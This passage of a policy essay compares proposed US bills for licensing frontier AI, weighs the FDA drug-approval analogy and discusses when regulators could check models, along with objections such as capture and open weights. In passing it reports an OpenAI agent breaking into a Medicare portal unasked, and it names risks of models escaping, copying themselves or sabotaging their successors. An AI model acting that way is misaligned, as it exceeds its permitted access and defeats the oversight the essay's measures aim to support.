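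That bill would also override state AI laws, as the July version of FRONTIER would have done for state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. A weak federal law that overrode the states would prevent California or New York from trying anything stronger. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked senators to set a minimum that states could exceed. The revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI and MONITOR all leave stronger state laws in place.

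### Prior approval

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification, as under FRONTIER.

The difference between blocking and approval is clearest when a regulator is short of staff or undecided. A model can then go on sale if the regulator only has the power to block it, but must stay in the laboratory if it needs prior approval. Under prior approval, developers must therefore produce evidence the regulator can understand, and a regulator can hold back a safe and useful product just by being slow.

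Some bills would set a weaker condition, that developers disclose information about an AI system before deploying it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes one such bill. The writer, at a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, welcomes the bill because it would create an institution that could later do more.

### Prohibition until safety is shown

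The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most restrictive of the American bills. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, a term the department's secretary would define and revise as the technology changed. Laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their data centres and digital systems. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years and that employees could be banned from the industry for ten.

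The bill would also outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. These traits are difficult to list because current systems may already have mild forms of the traits that would make a future system dangerous. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to models people already use.

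Some advocates of a ban do not want it to be permanent. In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. A developer could not meet those conditions just by testing its own model. It would have to persuade the rest of the field, including rivals who might prefer the ban to continue. But society would not have to rely on one regulator's reading of evidence that few people understand.

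### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Kevin Hassett's comparison of new AI models to drugs regulated by the FDA implies that models would need approval before release. The comparison works well as a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, who, like a drug company, knows the product best, profits from selling it and can pay for the tests.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define it as a system in which a company must carry out certain experiments and a government licence depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly, because regulators would struggle to define the product and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the harms. Harm may also spread from one AI system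 to others, and several companies may share control over how a model is built and used. They still think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

#### A defined use

The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, dose and group of patients. A frontier model has no equivalent, because the same model may draft a will or look for flaws in a bank's software, and testing every use would be impossible.

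A regulator could instead check a model only for a short list of catastrophic harms before approving it, and leave its other uses to ordinary law. Just Security describes cybersecurity as the most practical place to start, because a test can show fairly objectively whether a model exploits a real flaw. It is much harder to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Even a good hacking test measures only what a model can do when asked, and nobody had asked OpenAI's agent to break into the Medicare portal. To assess the risk of that kind of failure, the regulator would also need evidence about how the model behaves and how securely the developer confines it.

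#### Controlled trials

In a typical drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to others, then compare the results. Even a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss an injury that affects one person in 10,000.

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This failure of regulation was terrible but recoverable, because drugs harm people separately, so doctors can notice a pattern and stop prescribing.

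An AI model that copied itself to other computers, or helped someone start a pandemic, could do all of its harm at once. Regulators also could not test a model's effect on the whole world against a control group. Before approving a model, they would therefore have to catch rare failures that drug regulators leave to monitoring after sale, and they would have less reliable tests.

#### A fixed product

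A drug has a known formula, and every approved tablet should be the same, but Just Security notes that an AI model's behaviour can change with further training, the instructions people give it and the other systems it connects to.

The FDA already faces a version of this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It lets a manufacturer seek advance approval for a plan describing the changes it will make and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but any other change needs another review. An AI regulator could do the same for routine updates, and require a new application when a developer gave a model access to new tools or much more computing power. This approach would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people other than the developer could change it.

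#### Permission before the first trial

American drug law applies long before approval for sale, the stage that discussions of an "FDA for AI" usually focus on. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must send the FDA its laboratory data and trial plan, then wait 30 days. The FDA can put the trial on hold. If it does not, the company starts with a small group, often between 20 and 100 people, and moves to larger groups as evidence accumulates.

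The June order's 30-day review includes no power to put anything on hold. Staged permission may be the more useful half of the analogy for AI. A regulator could allow a model to run first in a closed network, then inside the company's wider systems, then with a few outside partners, and ask for stronger evidence at each step.

### When to check

A rule about public release applies only when a developer wants to release a model. By then the developer may have used the model for months to write code and train its successor. Thieves may also have stolen it, and they would ignore any licensing requirement.

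| Checkpoint | What a check could prevent | What it would miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Training in an insecure or badly confined setting | Abilities that do not exist yet | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Before internal deployment | An escape, or sabotage of later models | Misbehaviour or theft during training | SAFE AI Act |
| Before early access for partners | Attackers getting the model before defenders have prepared | Everything that happens inside the company | US order of June 2026 |
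| Before public release | Misuse by customers | Everything earlier | MONITOR Act |
| After release | Further harm, if the developer can withdraw the model | The first harm | The Commission's power to withdraw a model |

Suppose a model has a total risk p of causing a catastrophe, and a share s of that risk arises before public release. A perfect check at release removes all the later risk and leaves

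p × s

If p is 1 per cent and s is 40 per cent, even the strictest check leaves a risk of 0.4 per cent. The share s could also grow, because a developer that expects regulators to refuse its best model may keep using it internally, where it needs no approval.

Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. California requires the companies its law covers to send the state summaries of the risk from internal use. The EU's main duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. The AI Act's preamble excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether using a model to help train the next one falls within that exception. The organisations that signed ARI's letter, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, want models examined before both internal and external deployment.

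Earlier checks are also difficult, because a model changes constantly during training. Developers may save many versions a week, and no regulator could approve each one. A regulator could instead license the setting in which the model is trained, as governments license laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Before training, the developer would have to show that its network was closed, its model was protected from theft and its monitoring had been tested. The regulator would carry out another review when tests showed a large gain in ability. Such a licence would have covered the OpenAI agent that reached the Medicare portal.

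### Objections to licensing

#### Regulatory capture

Regulators may come to serve the industry they supervise, because they depend on it for information, staff or money. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer would hire its own verifier, so the verifier would have a reason to keep its client happy. The Super Intelligence Force may go further and let industry leaders set up their own safety standards organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

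Requiring approval in advance may not prevent harm if the regulator relies on the company to check its own product. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. In 2018 and 2019, a flight-control system that regulators had not fully understood pushed down the noses of two of the aircraft, and they crashed, killing 346 people.

Capture weakens every form of regulation, but under licensing the public may also trust the official certificate too much. SAFE AI reduces the danger by having government staff run the tests. FRONTIER's summary lists an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent. Publishing the reasons for each approval would also help, since outsiders could then find mistakes. All of these measures depend on people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies that build them.

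#### Entrenched incumbents

Licensing can protect large companies from competition. If an application costs $50 million, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, but half for one earning $100 million. According to CSIS's paper, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and critics suspected it wanted to keep rivals out. Small laboratories also dislike the White House's private testing framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the framework may quietly give some companies a head start.

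Legislators can limit this effect by exempting small models. The threshold should depend mainly on what a model can do or how much computing power was used to train it, because a small company could build a dangerous model. FRONTIER's revenue test protects small sellers but also exempts a rich laboratory that sells nothing. Public funding for independent tests would be a safer way to help small applicants. Where only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, licensing adds little to their advantage.

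#### Open-weight models

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and users can remove the safeguards. Strict approval requirements could therefore end the release of powerful open models, which many researchers and small companies rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that this would leave society dependent on a few suppliers.

That loss is real, but checking open models beforehand is also more valuable because they can't be recalled. A regulator can let a company release a closed model gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it can't reverse a decision to allow the release of open weights. The sensible compromise is to approve open models unless tests show that they could help cause a catastrophe once someone removes their safeguards. This would not stop a foreign developer from publishing an equally capable model, though it could give defenders time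 to prepare.

#### Foreign competitors

Trump withdrew the May draft of his order partly because he feared it would slow American companies in their race with China. Blocking an American model also prevents less harm if a Chinese developer soon releases a comparable one.

This objection is strongest for misuse, because a criminal can use any developer's model. It is weaker for accidents, because an American laboratory that keeps its agents in a closed network lowers the risk that they escape, whatever a Chinese laboratory does. Governments can also apply their rules to foreign companies that want to sell in their markets, as the EU does and Australia plans to.

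International proposals try to remove countries' incentive to undercut one another. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, if they regulated their AI developers to an agreed standard. Members would refuse to trade in certain AI-related goods with countries that failed. They modelled this on the bodies that check countries' aviation and shipping safety. Miotti's worldwide cap on computing power would go much further, and would need inspectors who could find large data centres and see what ran in them. No such system exists. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists dialogue between the US and China among the priorities for the task force.

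#### Concentrated state power

A government that can withhold permission to build AI can use that power to reward its friends and punish its critics. If only approved companies may build the most powerful AI, and officials have complete access to their systems, a president could more easily take control of that AI, which would raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship.

Some current arrangements justify this concern. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the federal testing centre, now called CAISSI, to report to it informally, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to Nolan, Trahan argues that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

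The July version of FRONTIER has the most detailed protections. Emergency orders would expire, Congress would receive a copy of each one, and developers could appeal to a federal court. No other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could not improvise such restrictions. But the government would bear the burden of proof, and a court might lift the restrictions on a dangerous model because officials could not prove the danger in time.

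Legislators can partly avoid that trade-off. A law could require the developer to prove that its model is safe, but let courts overturn a refusal to approve it if the regulator ignored evidence, treated similar companies differently or acted on political orders. American courts already review many FDA decisions in roughly this way. They ask whether the agency acted reasonably, and a company does not win simply because the FDA has not proved its drug dangerous.
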